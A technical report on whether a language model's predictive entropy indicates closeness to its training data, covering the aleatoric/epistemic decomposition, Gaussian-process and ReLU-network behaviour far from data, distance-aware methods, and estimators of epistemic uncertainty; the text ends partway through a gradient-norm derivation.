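# Predictive entropy as a measure of closeness to training data, and its limits for detecting unfamiliar inputs

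## Entropy, epistemic uncertainty and the claim about training data

Predictive entropy measures how widely a language model spreads its probability over the possible continuations of a text. It is low when one continuation has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread over many. Researchers use it and related quantities to estimate how reliable a model's output is, to flag false statements, and to recognise inputs unlike anything in the training data.

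Using predictive entropy to recognise unfamiliar inputs assumes that a model is uncertain where its training data were thin. If so, a fall in entropy as the model writes might mean that the output is moving towards material the data covered well. The measure is attractive because anyone with access to a model's probabilities can compute its entropy, whereas few outsiders can inspect its training set. But the assumption conflates several quantities, including two kinds of uncertainty that predictive entropy adds into a single number.

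### From next-token probabilities to entropy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, often of about 50,000 entries. Given the text so far, the network computes a raw score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. A decoding rule then picks one token to add to the text, and the computation repeats. Unlike an image classifier, which produces one distribution over a fixed list of labels, a language model produces a new distribution at every step, as Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*. Its uncertainty is therefore a series of values.

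Write p(v) for the probability of token v at a given step. The predictive entropy at that step is the Shannon entropy of the distribution:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and with base-2 logarithms the result is in bits. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. It is highest when every token is equally likely, at about 15.6 bits for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens.

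Intermediate values are harder to interpret. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues, 2026) gives three example distributions. In the first, the token "the" has probability 0.15 and a thousand other tokens share the rest, which gives an entropy of about 9.1 bits. In the second, "the" and "a" each have probability 0.5, which gives 1 bit. In the third, "the" has probability 0.95 and the remaining 0.05 is spread evenly over 49,999 tokens, which gives about 1.07 bits. The third distribution has slightly higher entropy than the second, even though it strongly favors one token, because the long tail of improbable tokens contributes almost all of its entropy. Some definitions remove the tail. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the most probable candidates and rescales their probabilities to sum to one.

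Dentan and colleagues treat "predictive entropy" and "token entropy" as synonyms, while *LProp* (2026) reserves "predictive entropy" for whole sampled outputs and estimates it by averaging their negative log-probabilities. In this report, "predictive entropy" means the next-token quantity unless otherwise stated. Perplexity, a related measure, is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the tokens of a text. It depends only on the probabilities of the tokens that occur, whereas entropy also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability.

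### Two kinds of uncertainty in one number

Grünefeld and colleagues use a coin to introduce the distinction between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Someone who has flipped a new coin a few times is uncertain about the next flip because flips are random. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and more practice with the coin won't reduce it. They are also unsure whether the coin is fair, which is epistemic uncertainty that a thousand more flips would largely resolve. The same distinction applies to text. Dentan and colleagues give the example of a model completing a price that begins "$1,". If both "699" and "499" get high probability, the model lacks a fact. A few tokens later, it may divide its probability between "an" and "the", where only the wording is uncertain. Entropy rises in both places and doesn't distinguish between the two kinds of uncertainty.

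The standard way to separate the two uses the posterior, the probability distribution over model parameters that remains plausible after seeing the training data. Let θ stand for the parameters, x for the input and y for the output. Then

H(y|x) = E[H(y|x,θ)] + I(y;θ)

The left side is the entropy of the prediction averaged over all plausible models. The first term on the right is the entropy of each plausible model's own prediction, averaged over the models. It measures the uncertainty that would remain even if someone knew the correct parameters, so it counts as aleatoric. The second term is the mutual information between output and parameters. It is large when plausible models disagree, and it counts as epistemic. The algebra is uncontroversial, and *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) calls the identity a trivial result of information theory. Any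 dispute is about whether the two terms properly measure aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

Two equally plausible models and two possible next tokens are enough to show how it works.

| Model A | Model B | Total entropy | Aleatoric part | Epistemic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 |
| 90/10 | 10/90 | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 100/0 | 0/100 | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit |

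The average prediction is 50/50 in every row, so the total uncertainty is always 1 bit. When both models predict 50/50, they agree, and all of the uncertainty is aleatoric. When one model gives the first token a probability of 1 and the other gives the second token a probability of 1, all of it is epistemic. Someone who sees only the total cannot tell these cases apart.

If the total, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction, is low, the epistemic part must be low too, because neither part can be negative. But hardly anyone working with large language models has an averaged prediction, because they have only one trained model. In the bottom row of the table, each model has an entropy of zero on its own, so a user of either would see perfect confidence and no sign that the models disagree.

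This is why the literature conventionally counts the entropy of a single model as aleatoric. According to *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021), fixing one hypothesis essentially removes the epistemic uncertainty, leaving only aleatoric entropy. *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP* (2026) calculates the epistemic term as the entropy of the sampled models' average prediction minus the average of their entropies. With only one model, this difference is zero by construction, so it gives no information about gaps in the model's knowledge.

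Some evidence suggests that the epistemic uncertainty entropy misses matters in practice. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) uses disagreement between different models as the epistemic score and scores aleatoric uncertainty separately. Among the 5% of outputs with the lowest aleatoric scores, the models still disagreed significantly more on wrong answers than on right ones.

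Not all papers follow this convention. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) describes predictive entropy as total uncertainty, works with samples from a single model, and leaves out mutual information because it is hard to estimate for very large models. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025) defines aleatoric uncertainty as the entropy of the true distribution and epistemic uncertainty as the gap between the true distribution and the model's. Under these definitions, a single model's entropy measures neither. If the true distribution is 50/50 and the model predicts 90/10, the aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit, the epistemic uncertainty is about 0.74 bits, and the model's entropy is 0.47 bits.

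A badly undertrained model may produce nearly flat distributions everywhere only because it has seen too little data, yet the convention would still classify that entropy as "aleatoric". A single model's entropy can therefore respond to missing data, but we can't tell from the entropy alone when it does.

### The claim, and its looser versions

Grünefeld and colleagues studied how uncertainty changes along a trace, the intermediate text that a model generates before its final answer. They describe epistemic uncertainty as how much the training data inform a model about a particular prediction. They write that a decrease in this uncertainty during generation can be interpreted as "being closer" to regions of the output space encountered during training.

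That sentence refers only to epistemic uncertainty, which the paper estimates from the gradient of an output's probability. The paper lists entropy as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty, so under its classification, a falling entropy curve is not evidence that a model is approaching its training data.

Many papers still draw similar inferences from entropy or likelihood alone. *GRADE* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for detecting gaps in a model's knowledge, takes low next-token entropy to imply that the model knows well what to generate next. *Are These Even Words?* (2025) interprets low perplexity under a speech model as a sign that a sequence is statistically closer to the real speech in the training distribution. *From Unfamiliar to Familiar* (2026) describes a standard test that treats low perplexity as a sign that a text is familiar and therefore more likely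 to have been in the training set.

These readings have some basis, because pretraining adjusts a model to give high probability, and therefore low perplexity, to the training text. But high probability does not imply that a passage resembles the training text. A model can also give very high probability to the fortieth repetition of a phrase, or to the next number in a count, even if the passage has no counterpart in the corpus.

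### What "close" can mean

The three looser readings define closeness differently. Membership, the strictest, is whether a particular text was in the training set. Text overlap is the degree to which an output's wording matches the corpus, such as how many of its phrases occur there. Corpus coverage also counts how often the wording occurs, so a stock legal disclaimer scores far higher than a sentence that appeared once.

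Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, directly measured how often a model's high-probability output appears in its training data. They took passages in which a 6.9-billion-parameter model had given every token a probability of at least 0.9, cut them into six-token windows, and searched the training corpus for exact matches. Only 41% of the 4,701 windows had a match, ranging from 25% for nuclear physics to 67% for drugs. The search may have missed some matches because its index split text into tokens differently from the model. An output without an exact match could also be close to the training data in another sense.

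One such sense is distance in features, measured by comparing the internal activations that a network computes for different texts. A paraphrase can lie very near a training document by this measure without sharing a phrase with it. Another sense is density, the amount of training data surrounding a point. A text right beside one isolated training example is close by distance but lies in a region of low density. Even a member of the training set, such as an unusual telephone number that appears once in the corpus, may have almost no other training data near it.

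Grünefeld and colleagues do not specify a distance measure for their phrase. The word "regions" suggests density or feature distance much more than membership, but anyone testing the claim has to choose a measure.

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection turns closeness to the training data into a yes-or-no decision. An input is OOD if it comes from a different distribution than the training data, and in-distribution (ID) otherwise. In the lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Valdenegro-Toro (2026) describes a detector that scores each input and rejects it if the score reaches a threshold. He also distinguishes near OOD inputs, which lie close to the training set in feature space and are hard to detect, from far OOD inputs, which are easy to detect.

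Studies in this area often report two measures, AUROC and FPR@95. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The positive cases may be OOD inputs or, in tests of reliability, correct answers. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that a detector wrongly accepts as ID when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs.

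The same AUROC can occur with very different values of FPR@95. Suppose 90% of OOD inputs score as more uncertain than every ID input, and the other 10% as less uncertain than every ID input. AUROC is then 0.90 and FPR@95 is 10%. If instead every OOD input scores as more uncertain than 90% of ID inputs and less uncertain than the other 10%, AUROC is still 0.90, but a threshold that accepts 95% of ID inputs also accepts every OOD input, so FPR@95 is 100%.

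### The steps the reading needs

For a falling number to show that an output is nearing the training data, three things have to be true:

1. Epistemic uncertainty is lower where there is more relevant training data.
2. The number someone computes follows epistemic uncertainty.
3. A low value of that number occurs mainly near the training data, and seldom elsewhere.

The view that model uncertainty is higher where training data is sparse is close to textbook doctrine. Valdenegro-Toro describes model uncertainty as inversely related to the density of training points, and *Confidence over Time* (2026) locates epistemic uncertainty in regions where training coverage is sparse or absent. But adding data doesn't always reduce epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) gives an example with two possible inputs, 0 and 1, and a hidden fair bit. All training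 examples have input 0, and their labels are coin flips unrelated to the bit. At input 1, the label equals the bit, so its uncertainty is one full bit, all of it epistemic by the mutual-information measure. Even a million more examples at input 0 would not reduce this uncertainty, although one example at input 1 would remove it.

Young concludes that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty, as mutual information and as whatever more training data removes, cannot both hold. This weakens only slightly the reading of uncertainty as distance from the training data, because the uncertain input in this case is away from the data. But the assumption that a larger dataset must reduce uncertainty fails, since more English text of the same sort may not reduce a model's uncertainty about a language missing from that text.

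Mutual information, the right measure of epistemic uncertainty, is also hard to compute. It requires a posterior over billions of parameters, and Grünefeld and colleagues think it has no tractable estimator at that scale. Every practical method uses a substitute, which may measure something else.

Even a good estimate of uncertainty doesn't establish that an input is close to the training data, since uncertainty could also be low in many places far from the data. Valdenegro-Toro gives a small example with a network trained on handwritten digits and tested on pictures of clothing. Entropy separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.97, but the network's predictions for some of the clothing still had very low entropy.

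Using predictive entropy to judge reliability also assumes that outputs close to the training data tend to be correct. Kang and colleagues argue that a model is more likely to fabricate when it must produce output where it lacks knowledge, so epistemic uncertainty should help to detect fabrication. This is plausible when the training data has gaps, but it doesn't help with errors in the data, because a misconception that the corpus repeats thousands of times is close to the training set by any of the measures above.

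## When uncertainty does and does not grow with distance from the data

In at least one kind of model, uncertainty is an exact measure of distance from the training data. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before the model has any data, the function's value at each input has a prior variance, and a kernel specifies how closely the values at two inputs vary together. With the widely used radial basis function (RBF) kernel, this depends only on the distance between the inputs:

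k(x, x′) = exp(−(x − x′)² / 2ℓ²)

The length scale ℓ is roughly how far one has to move before the function can change much. Each observation reduces the variance at nearby inputs. *Regression*, the second chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (2006), gives the variance that remains at a new input x after noise-free observations:

variance(x) = k(x, x) − kₓᵀ K⁻¹ kₓ

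Here K contains the kernel values for every pair of training inputs, and the vector kₓ contains those between x and each training input. The first term is the prior variance, and the second is how much the observations reduce it. The labels don't appear in the formula.

With a single training point at 0, a prior variance of 1 and a length scale of 1, the variance at x is 1 − exp(−x²), which is 0.22 at x = 0.5, 0.63 at x = 1 and 0.98 at x = 2. Changing the label from 3 to −300 would change the predictions but not the variances. The entropy of a Gaussian prediction rises with its variance, so in this model entropy also rises with distance. Anyone who knows the variance can work out how far x is from 0.

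The result still depends on the kernel's assumptions. With a length scale of 3, the variance at x = 2 would be 0.36. Rasmussen and Williams choose the length scale by fitting it to the data, including the labels, so labels affect the uncertainty indirectly. A different kernel can remove the link with distance. Suppose the function must be a straight line through the origin, f(x) = wx, with an unknown slope w. One noise-free observation at x = 10 determines w, so the variance is zero everywhere, even at x = 1,000,000, which is reasonable if the function really is such a line.

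Neural networks have built-in assumptions. *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (2021) explains that an infinitely wide network with a suitable prior over its weights is a Gaussian process whose kernel depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function applied between layers. *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (2021) compared kernels on training data arranged in two circles. Only the RBF kernel gave uncertainty that could reveal outliers at the center or in the gap between the circles.

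### Why a classifier can become more confident far away

The table compares the predictive entropy of a logistic classifier with the variance of a Gaussian process. The classifier has one input, x, and gives the positive class the probability sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Its training data are negative examples near −2 and positive examples near 2. The Gaussian process has noise-free training points at −2 and 2. Entropies are in nats (1 nat is about 1.44 bits).

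| Input x | Distance to nearest training point | Gaussian process variance | Classifier entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.69 nats |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.37 nats |
| 4 | 2 | 0.98 | 0.09 nats |
| 10 | 8 | 1.00 | 0.0005 nats |

The inputs 0 and 4 are equally far from the training data, and the Gaussian process is about equally uncertain at both. The classifier's entropy is at its maximum at 0 and close to zero at 4, because entropy measures distance from the decision boundary, the point where the two classes are equally likely. As the input moves right, past the data, it also moves away from the boundary, and entropy falls.

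Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that the same thing happens in ReLU networks, a large class of neural networks that use the activation function max(0, t), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. Under a very mild condition on the weights, multiplying almost any input by a larger and larger number α makes the probability of one class approach 1.

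As long as no unit in the network switches between zero and a positive value, the network computes a linear function plus a constant. This divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, each with its own linear function. A ray from the origin must eventually enter one of these regions and stay there. In that region, the gap between two class scores is cα + b, where c and b are constants and α increases with distance from the origin. Unless c is zero, the gap grows without limit, and the softmax probability approaches 1.

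Adjusting the output afterwards does not solve the problem. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides all scores by a constant. With a temperature of 10, the logistic classifier would have the same entropy at x = 100 as it had at x = 10 before scaling, so its entropy would still fall towards zero as x grows.

Hein and colleagues contrast this with an RBF network, whose class scores are weighted sums of bumps centered on the training points. Far from every training point, the bumps approach zero and the classes become nearly equally likely. Hein and colleagues also derive a distance beyond which this is guaranteed. For example, with ten classes, a bump width parameter γ of 1, and weights that differ between any two classes by at most 10 in total, every class has a probability between 0.09 and 0.11 once the nearest training point is about 2.2 units away.

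The theorem about ReLU networks applies only when inputs can grow without limit. Pixel values usually lie between 0 and 1, and a sequence of tokens can't be scaled up like a number. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also tend to use smoother activation functions such as GELU, but these may not do much to prevent overconfidence. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, trained small GELU networks to fit x² between −3 and 3, and in 14 of 15 cases the output kept growing in both directions outside that range. If class scores moved apart in the same way, the overconfidence would return, although transformers also contain normalization layers that limit the size of their activations. The theorem therefore doesn't predict how confident a language model will be on a strange prompt, but it rules out the general claim that distance from the data makes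 a network uncertain.

### What averaging over models changes

A single trained network ignores the uncertainty in its weights. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied what happens in a two-class ReLU network when the weights have a Gaussian distribution instead of fixed values. If the score at input x has mean m(x) and variance v(x), the averaged probability is approximately

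sigmoid( m(x) / √(1 + πv(x)/8) )

Far from the data, m grows in proportion to distance and v in proportion to its square. The numerator and denominator then grow at the same rate, so the ratio levels off and the confidence stays below a limit less than 1. A Gaussian distribution over the last layer's weights is enough to produce this effect. The averaging doesn't move the decision boundary, so it doesn't reduce accuracy.

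But a limit on confidence doesn't make total uncertainty grow with distance. Suppose the slope in the logistic example is uncertain, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Total entropy, the entropy of the prediction averaged over slopes, falls from 0.53 nats at x = 2 to 0.44 nats at x = 10. Its epistemic part, the mutual information between the label and the slope, rises from 0.18 to 0.36 nats. Very far from the data, almost every plausible slope gives a near-certain answer, but the 16% of slopes that are negative give the opposite answer to the rest. Here epistemic uncertainty behaves as the reading requires, but predictive entropy doesn't, even though it comes from a full average over models.

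The limit may also be too high to be useful. If the slope's standard deviation is 0.2, the formula allows a confidence of up to 0.9997. A wider distribution over the weights lowers the limit, but it also lowers confidence near the training data, where high confidence may be justified. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020), by the same three authors, traces the problem to the variance, which grows only with the square of distance. Adding infinitely many ReLU features makes the variance grow with the cube of distance. The fraction's denominator then grows faster than its numerator, so the probability approaches one half far from the data.

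### Building distance into a network

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, call a model distance-aware if some summary of its prediction, such as entropy or variance, is a monotonic function of the input's distance from the training data. To argue for this property, they look for the prediction with the smallest worst-case loss, since training data give no information about labels outside the training domain. They find that this prediction is a mixture of the model's usual prediction, weighted by the probability that the input belongs to the training domain, and a uniform distribution over the labels, weighted by the probability that it doesn't. A model needs some measure of how far an input is from its training data to get these weights right.

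Ordinary classifiers lack such a measure. They calculate each class score as an inner product between the input's hidden representation and a weight vector, so confidence depends on distance from the decision boundaries. Liu and colleagues make two changes to correct this, and call the resulting method SNGP:

1. They replace the output layer with an approximate Gaussian process with an RBF kernel, so that variance depends on distance between hidden representations.
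2. They limit the size of the weights in the hidden layers, a step known as spectral normalization, so that distances between hidden representations stay roughly proportional to distances between inputs.

The second change matters because the Gaussian process computes uncertainty from distances between the representations that the hidden layers produce. If those layers gave an unfamiliar input almost the same representation as a training example, the output layer would assign it about as little uncertainty as the training example.

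The formula in SNGP's definition measures distance from the training data as the average squared distance to the training points. Distance to the nearest training point is a much better match for the variance of an RBF Gaussian process, which Liu and colleagues give as a model case of distance awareness. For training points at −2 and 2, the average squared distance is x² + 4, which is smallest at x = 0, in the middle of the gap, but the variance is 0.96 there and zero at the training points. *Draining Fictitious Knots* (2026) uses distance to the nearest training point, and tests a model by sampling directions and counting how often uncertainty rises as one moves away from that point.

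A model also needs more than distance awareness. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), a later paper on SNGP, treats distance from the training data and distance from the decision boundary as equally important. An ambiguous input can lie in the middle of the training data, and a model should be uncertain about it too.

### A test with known answers

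Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025), in *Calibrated and uncertain?*, tested whether common methods become uncertain far from their training data. They generated artificial data with two input features and two classes, so they knew the true class probabilities everywhere. The tails of the data began 20 to 30 units from the center, the near out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs lay 80 to 120 units away, and the far OOD inputs lay 700 to 1,000 away. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the predicted class probability across the plausible models.

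Four of the six methods used neural networks: an ensemble of separately trained networks, an ensemble with a modified loss, evidential deep learning (which trains one network to output its own uncertainty) and Monte Carlo dropout (which switches off random units and compares the predictions). With ReLU activations, these methods usually gave nearly all the probability to one class, with almost zero uncertainty, on both sets of out-of-distribution inputs. The evidential method gave noisier results on one dataset, and in one case the members of an ensemble diverged. The Gaussian process gave probabilities of about 0.5 and high uncertainty.

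The ensembles showed little epistemic uncertainty because their members nearly always extrapolated to the same answer. *UfM* (2026) found a related problem in networks that estimate depth from images. An ensemble's entropy stayed comparatively low on outdoor scenes where accuracy was close to zero.

Changing other settings did not reliably fix the networks. Grefsrud and colleagues found that ReLU networks with higher OOD uncertainty tended to perform worse on ordinary test data. Replacing ReLU with the bounded tanh function helped only sometimes. The Gaussian process also failed when the two classes had identical distributions. Fitting its kernel to the data then drove its prior variance towards zero, and its uncertainty was close to zero everywhere. Grefsrud and colleagues warn against generalizing beyond their three small datasets, which have little in common with text. Their experiment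 is still a useful counterexample, since the methods failed on a problem far simpler than language.

It also shows a drawback of tying uncertainty to distance. On one of the two main datasets, the networks' confident predictions in the tails of the test data were almost exactly right, while the Gaussian process's predictions stayed too close to 0.5. In one test by Rocha and colleagues, a model that had recovered the exact rule behind the data could determine the answers to 56.3% of the distant queries from the training data alone. Distance-based measures ranked those queries as the most uncertain, and ensembles of networks got them wrong with high confidence. Distance is a good guide to uncertainty only when nothing is known about how the pattern continues. If a function is known to be a straight line, for example, a distant input may be no harder to predict than a nearby one.

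### Why unfamiliar inputs often raise entropy anyway

In practice, classifiers are often less confident on unfamiliar inputs, which seems to contradict the theorem about ReLU networks. *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) argues that this happens because, as inputs become more unusual, a network's predictions tend towards a constant close to the best prediction it could make without using the input. For a classifier trained in the usual way, the best constant prediction gives each class a probability equal to its frequency in the training data.

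They tested this on eight datasets, mostly of images. They measured how unusual a set of test inputs was by training a separate small classifier to distinguish it from the training inputs. The easier the two were to tell apart, the closer the main network's average predictions were to the constant. Networks that predicted a mean and a variance gave larger variances on more unusual inputs, as the best constant prediction would, so the outputs were not simply getting weaker.

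In their account, training leaves the network's weight matrices sensitive to only a few directions in the space of hidden representations, and the representations of training inputs mostly lie along those directions. The representation of an unfamiliar input lies less along them, so it shrinks as it passes through the layers. Eventually the output comes mainly from the biases, the constants that each layer adds regardless of the input. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced an output close to the best constant prediction.

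This is compatible with the theorem, which concerns a different kind of unfamiliar input. Hein and colleagues multiply an input by ever larger numbers, so the signal through the network grows. Rotating or blurring an image keeps its pixel values in the same range but changes the pattern, and the signal shrinks. Rocha and colleagues also conclude that both results are correct in their own settings, and cite normalization layers as one reason large networks don't diverge. But normalization can't be the whole explanation, because Kang, Setlur and colleagues saw similar trends in small networks without these layers.

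The tendency has exceptions. Images of digits altered to fool a classifier produced larger representations than the originals, and predictions further from the constant. When a network estimated people's ages from photographs, its predictions moved towards the constant if the photographs were blurred, but away from it if they contained speckled noise. It predicted higher ages for the noisier pictures, possibly because it had learned to associate uneven texture with wrinkles. An unfamiliar input can thus produce a strong response if it contains a feature the network learned to use.

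The evidence for text is also weaker than for images. Only one of the eight datasets consisted of text (Amazon reviews), and its OOD test set contained only reviews that the model had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this selection alone could have moved the predictions closer to the constant.

Even where predictions tend toward the best constant prediction on unfamiliar inputs, their entropy will be high only if that constant prediction is spread across the classes. With ten equally common classes, the best constant prediction gives each a probability of 0.1, and its entropy is 3.3 bits, the maximum. But if 99% of the training examples for a medical screening model are healthy, the best constant prediction is 99% "healthy", with an entropy of only 0.08 bits. Such a model could confidently predict "healthy" for a completely unfamiliar scan, and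 have higher entropy on a borderline case much like its training data.

### What a language model falls back on

The answer a language model falls back on when a question is unfamiliar need not reflect its whole training set. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model after fine-tuning it to answer questions. They call a question unfamiliar if the model did badly on it before fine-tuning. This measures missing knowledge and doesn't directly measure distance from the training data. During fine-tuning, the model can't easily learn the right answers to unfamiliar questions, but it can reduce its loss by learning what answers to them usually look like. Kang and colleagues predicted that the model would later give the same blind guess to other unfamiliar questions.

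They tested this on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. In one version of the fine-tuning data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over the four letters. In another, half were B and half were C. The answers to familiar questions were evenly spread in both. As test questions became less familiar, the predictions of the model fine-tuned on the first version approached an even spread over four letters, which has an entropy of 2 bits. Those of the model fine-tuned on the second approached an even split between B and C, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Equally unfamiliar questions can therefore produce different entropies, depending on how the answers to unfamiliar questions were distributed in the fine-tuning data.

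In an experiment on trivia questions, the authors replaced the answers to unfamiliar fine-tuning questions with "I don't know". The model then gave this reply more often as test questions became less familiar. The authors also trained a model with the same number of "I don't know" labels, assigned without regard to familiarity. Its replies did not vary with familiarity, so the effect came from which examples had the label, not how many.

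Reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards instead of example answers, had a similar effect. In one multiple-choice experiment, the model gained 2 points for a correct answer and lost 3 for a wrong answer or a refusal. A random guess among four options then earns −1.75 points on average, which is better than refusing, and the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions. When there was no penalty for refusing, it increasingly refused to answer those questions.

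A model that nearly always refuses unfamiliar questions in the same words has very low entropy on those questions. It may have higher entropy on a familiar question that it can answer in several ways. Entropy alone would then make the unfamiliar questions look closer to the training data than the familiar one.

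## How epistemic uncertainty is estimated in a language model

Epistemic uncertainty depends on how much plausible models disagree, so measuring it directly takes more than one model, usually a trained ensemble. The compute needed for training limits ensembles to about five or ten members even for image classifiers, according to *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, and so few samples can miss whole regions of the posterior. For a large language model, each extra member would require another full training run.

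A Bayesian treatment estimates the posterior over a single network's weights. If the posterior is Gaussian, describing it requires a covariance matrix, which records how uncertain each weight is and how the uncertainties are related. For a model with 7 billion parameters, this matrix has 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries. Approximations that use less compute have requirements that language models seldom meet, as Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026) explain in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*. Monte Carlo dropout needs a network that was trained with dropout. The Laplace approximation estimates the covariance from the curvature of the training loss, so it needs the training data, which is usually unavailable.

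### A larger model as the reference

In early 2024, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues published *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, which replaced the posterior with a single larger model. They wanted to identify tokens where a model is uncertain because it lacks a fact, rather than because several wordings would work.

To separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, researchers ran the same text through the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model and a larger LLaMA model. Where the small model was uncertain and the large one had almost zero entropy, they labeled the small model's uncertainty epistemic. They then trained a linear classifier to predict this label from the small model's internal activations, so that it could work without the large model. On Wikipedia articles created after the models' training cutoff, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.94 when the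 larger model had 30 billion parameters. It reached 0.82 on computer code, even though it was trained only on Wikipedia.

The small model's entropy scored only 0.54 on the same Wikipedia test, but the test was designed to make entropy uninformative. Each classifier received only tokens from a narrow band of small-model entropy, because the two models' entropies are otherwise heavily correlated. The test also left out borderline tokens. When Ahdritz and colleagues included them, accuracy with the 65-billion-parameter reference fell from the high 80s to about 75%.

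The large model has gaps in its knowledge too, so the method misses facts that both models lack. It also provides little information about closeness to training data, because the models within each family are trained on the same data. If the large model is confident where the small one is not, a bigger network could learn the answer from the same corpus, so the text need not be far from that corpus.

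Ahdritz and colleagues also tried a method that needs no larger model. They put a candidate answer in the prompt as a hint and checked how readily the model copied it, expecting it to rely more on hints when it lacked knowledge. This gave AUROCs of up to 0.71 with LLaMA but failed with Pythia, another family of models. In *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, Wang and Holmes (2024) develop a more general version, in which epistemic uncertainty is the expected loss that further examples would remove. The model generates answers to extra questions, which are added to the prompt as if they were data. The uncertainty is all epistemic if one generated answer determines the next answer to the same question, and none of it is epistemic if the two are independent. The method needs no access to the model's parameters, but its justification assumes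 that a language model reading examples approximates Bayesian inference.

*Efficient Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation for Large Language Models via Knowledge Distillation* (Park, Yeom and colleagues, 2026) uses small draft models to estimate a large model's epistemic uncertainty without running the large model repeatedly.

### Objections to mutual information

Estimating epistemic uncertainty from a good sample of plausible models requires a measure of how much the models disagree. The usual measure is mutual information, but Wimmer, Sale and colleagues argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that it measures conflict between hypotheses more than ignorance. The table shows why, for a yes-no question whose probability of "yes" is unknown, and includes the variance of that probability as an alternative measure.

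| Plausible values for the probability of "yes" | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1, equally plausible | 0.28 bits | 0.083 |
| Either 0 or 1, equally plausible | 1 bit | 0.25 |
| Anything from 0.3 to 0.7, equally plausible | 0.04 bits | 0.013 |
| Anything from 0.6 to 1, equally plausible | 0.07 bits | 0.013 |

Statisticians commonly use the first row to represent complete ignorance, but its mutual information is far below that of the second row, which describes someone who already knows that the answer is certain one way or the other. The last two rows differ in mutual information, although their equally wide ranges suggest equal knowledge.

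Wimmer and colleagues are mistaken in their third objection, that mutual information can fall when the plausible values spread out around the same mean. Entropy is concave, so spreading the values around a fixed mean lowers the average entropy of the individual hypotheses and leaves more of the total to count as epistemic. In their example, the mean changes as well.

In their experiments with image classifiers and synthetic data, epistemic estimates were mostly low even when the training set was very small. In three of four cases, the aleatoric estimate fell as they added training data, although more data should not reduce aleatoric uncertainty. The aleatoric estimate apparently included some of the uncertainty due to missing data.

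In *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Sale, Hofman and colleagues (2024) propose measuring uncertainty separately for each label, which allows the use of variance. In the table, variance is the same for the two equally wide ranges. But complete ignorance gets only a third of the maximum score, so the first objection still applies. Sale and colleagues acknowledge that the principle behind that objection, that a uniform distribution should have the highest uncertainty, is controversial.

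### Deriving the gradient-norm estimate

Label-wise variance is the starting point for Grünefeld and colleagues, who need only one trained model and no training data. Take one possible output c, such as a particular token, and write p for the probability that a model with parameters θ gives it. The output either occurs or doesn't, so for known parameters its variance is p(1 − p). When the parameters are uncertain, the law of total variance gives

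total variance = E[p(1 − p)] + Var(p)

The average and the variance on the right are taken over the posterior. The first term is aleatoric uncertainty, and the second is epistemic because it measures how much plausible models disagree about the probability of c.

Training produces a single set of parameters, θ*. Close to θ*, a linear function approximates the probability:

p(θ) ≈ p(θ*) + gᵀ(θ − θ*)

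The vector g is the gradient of p, which states how fast p changes as each parameter changes. Since p(θ*) and θ* are constants, they add nothing to the variance, so

Var(p) ≈ gᵀ Cov(θ) g

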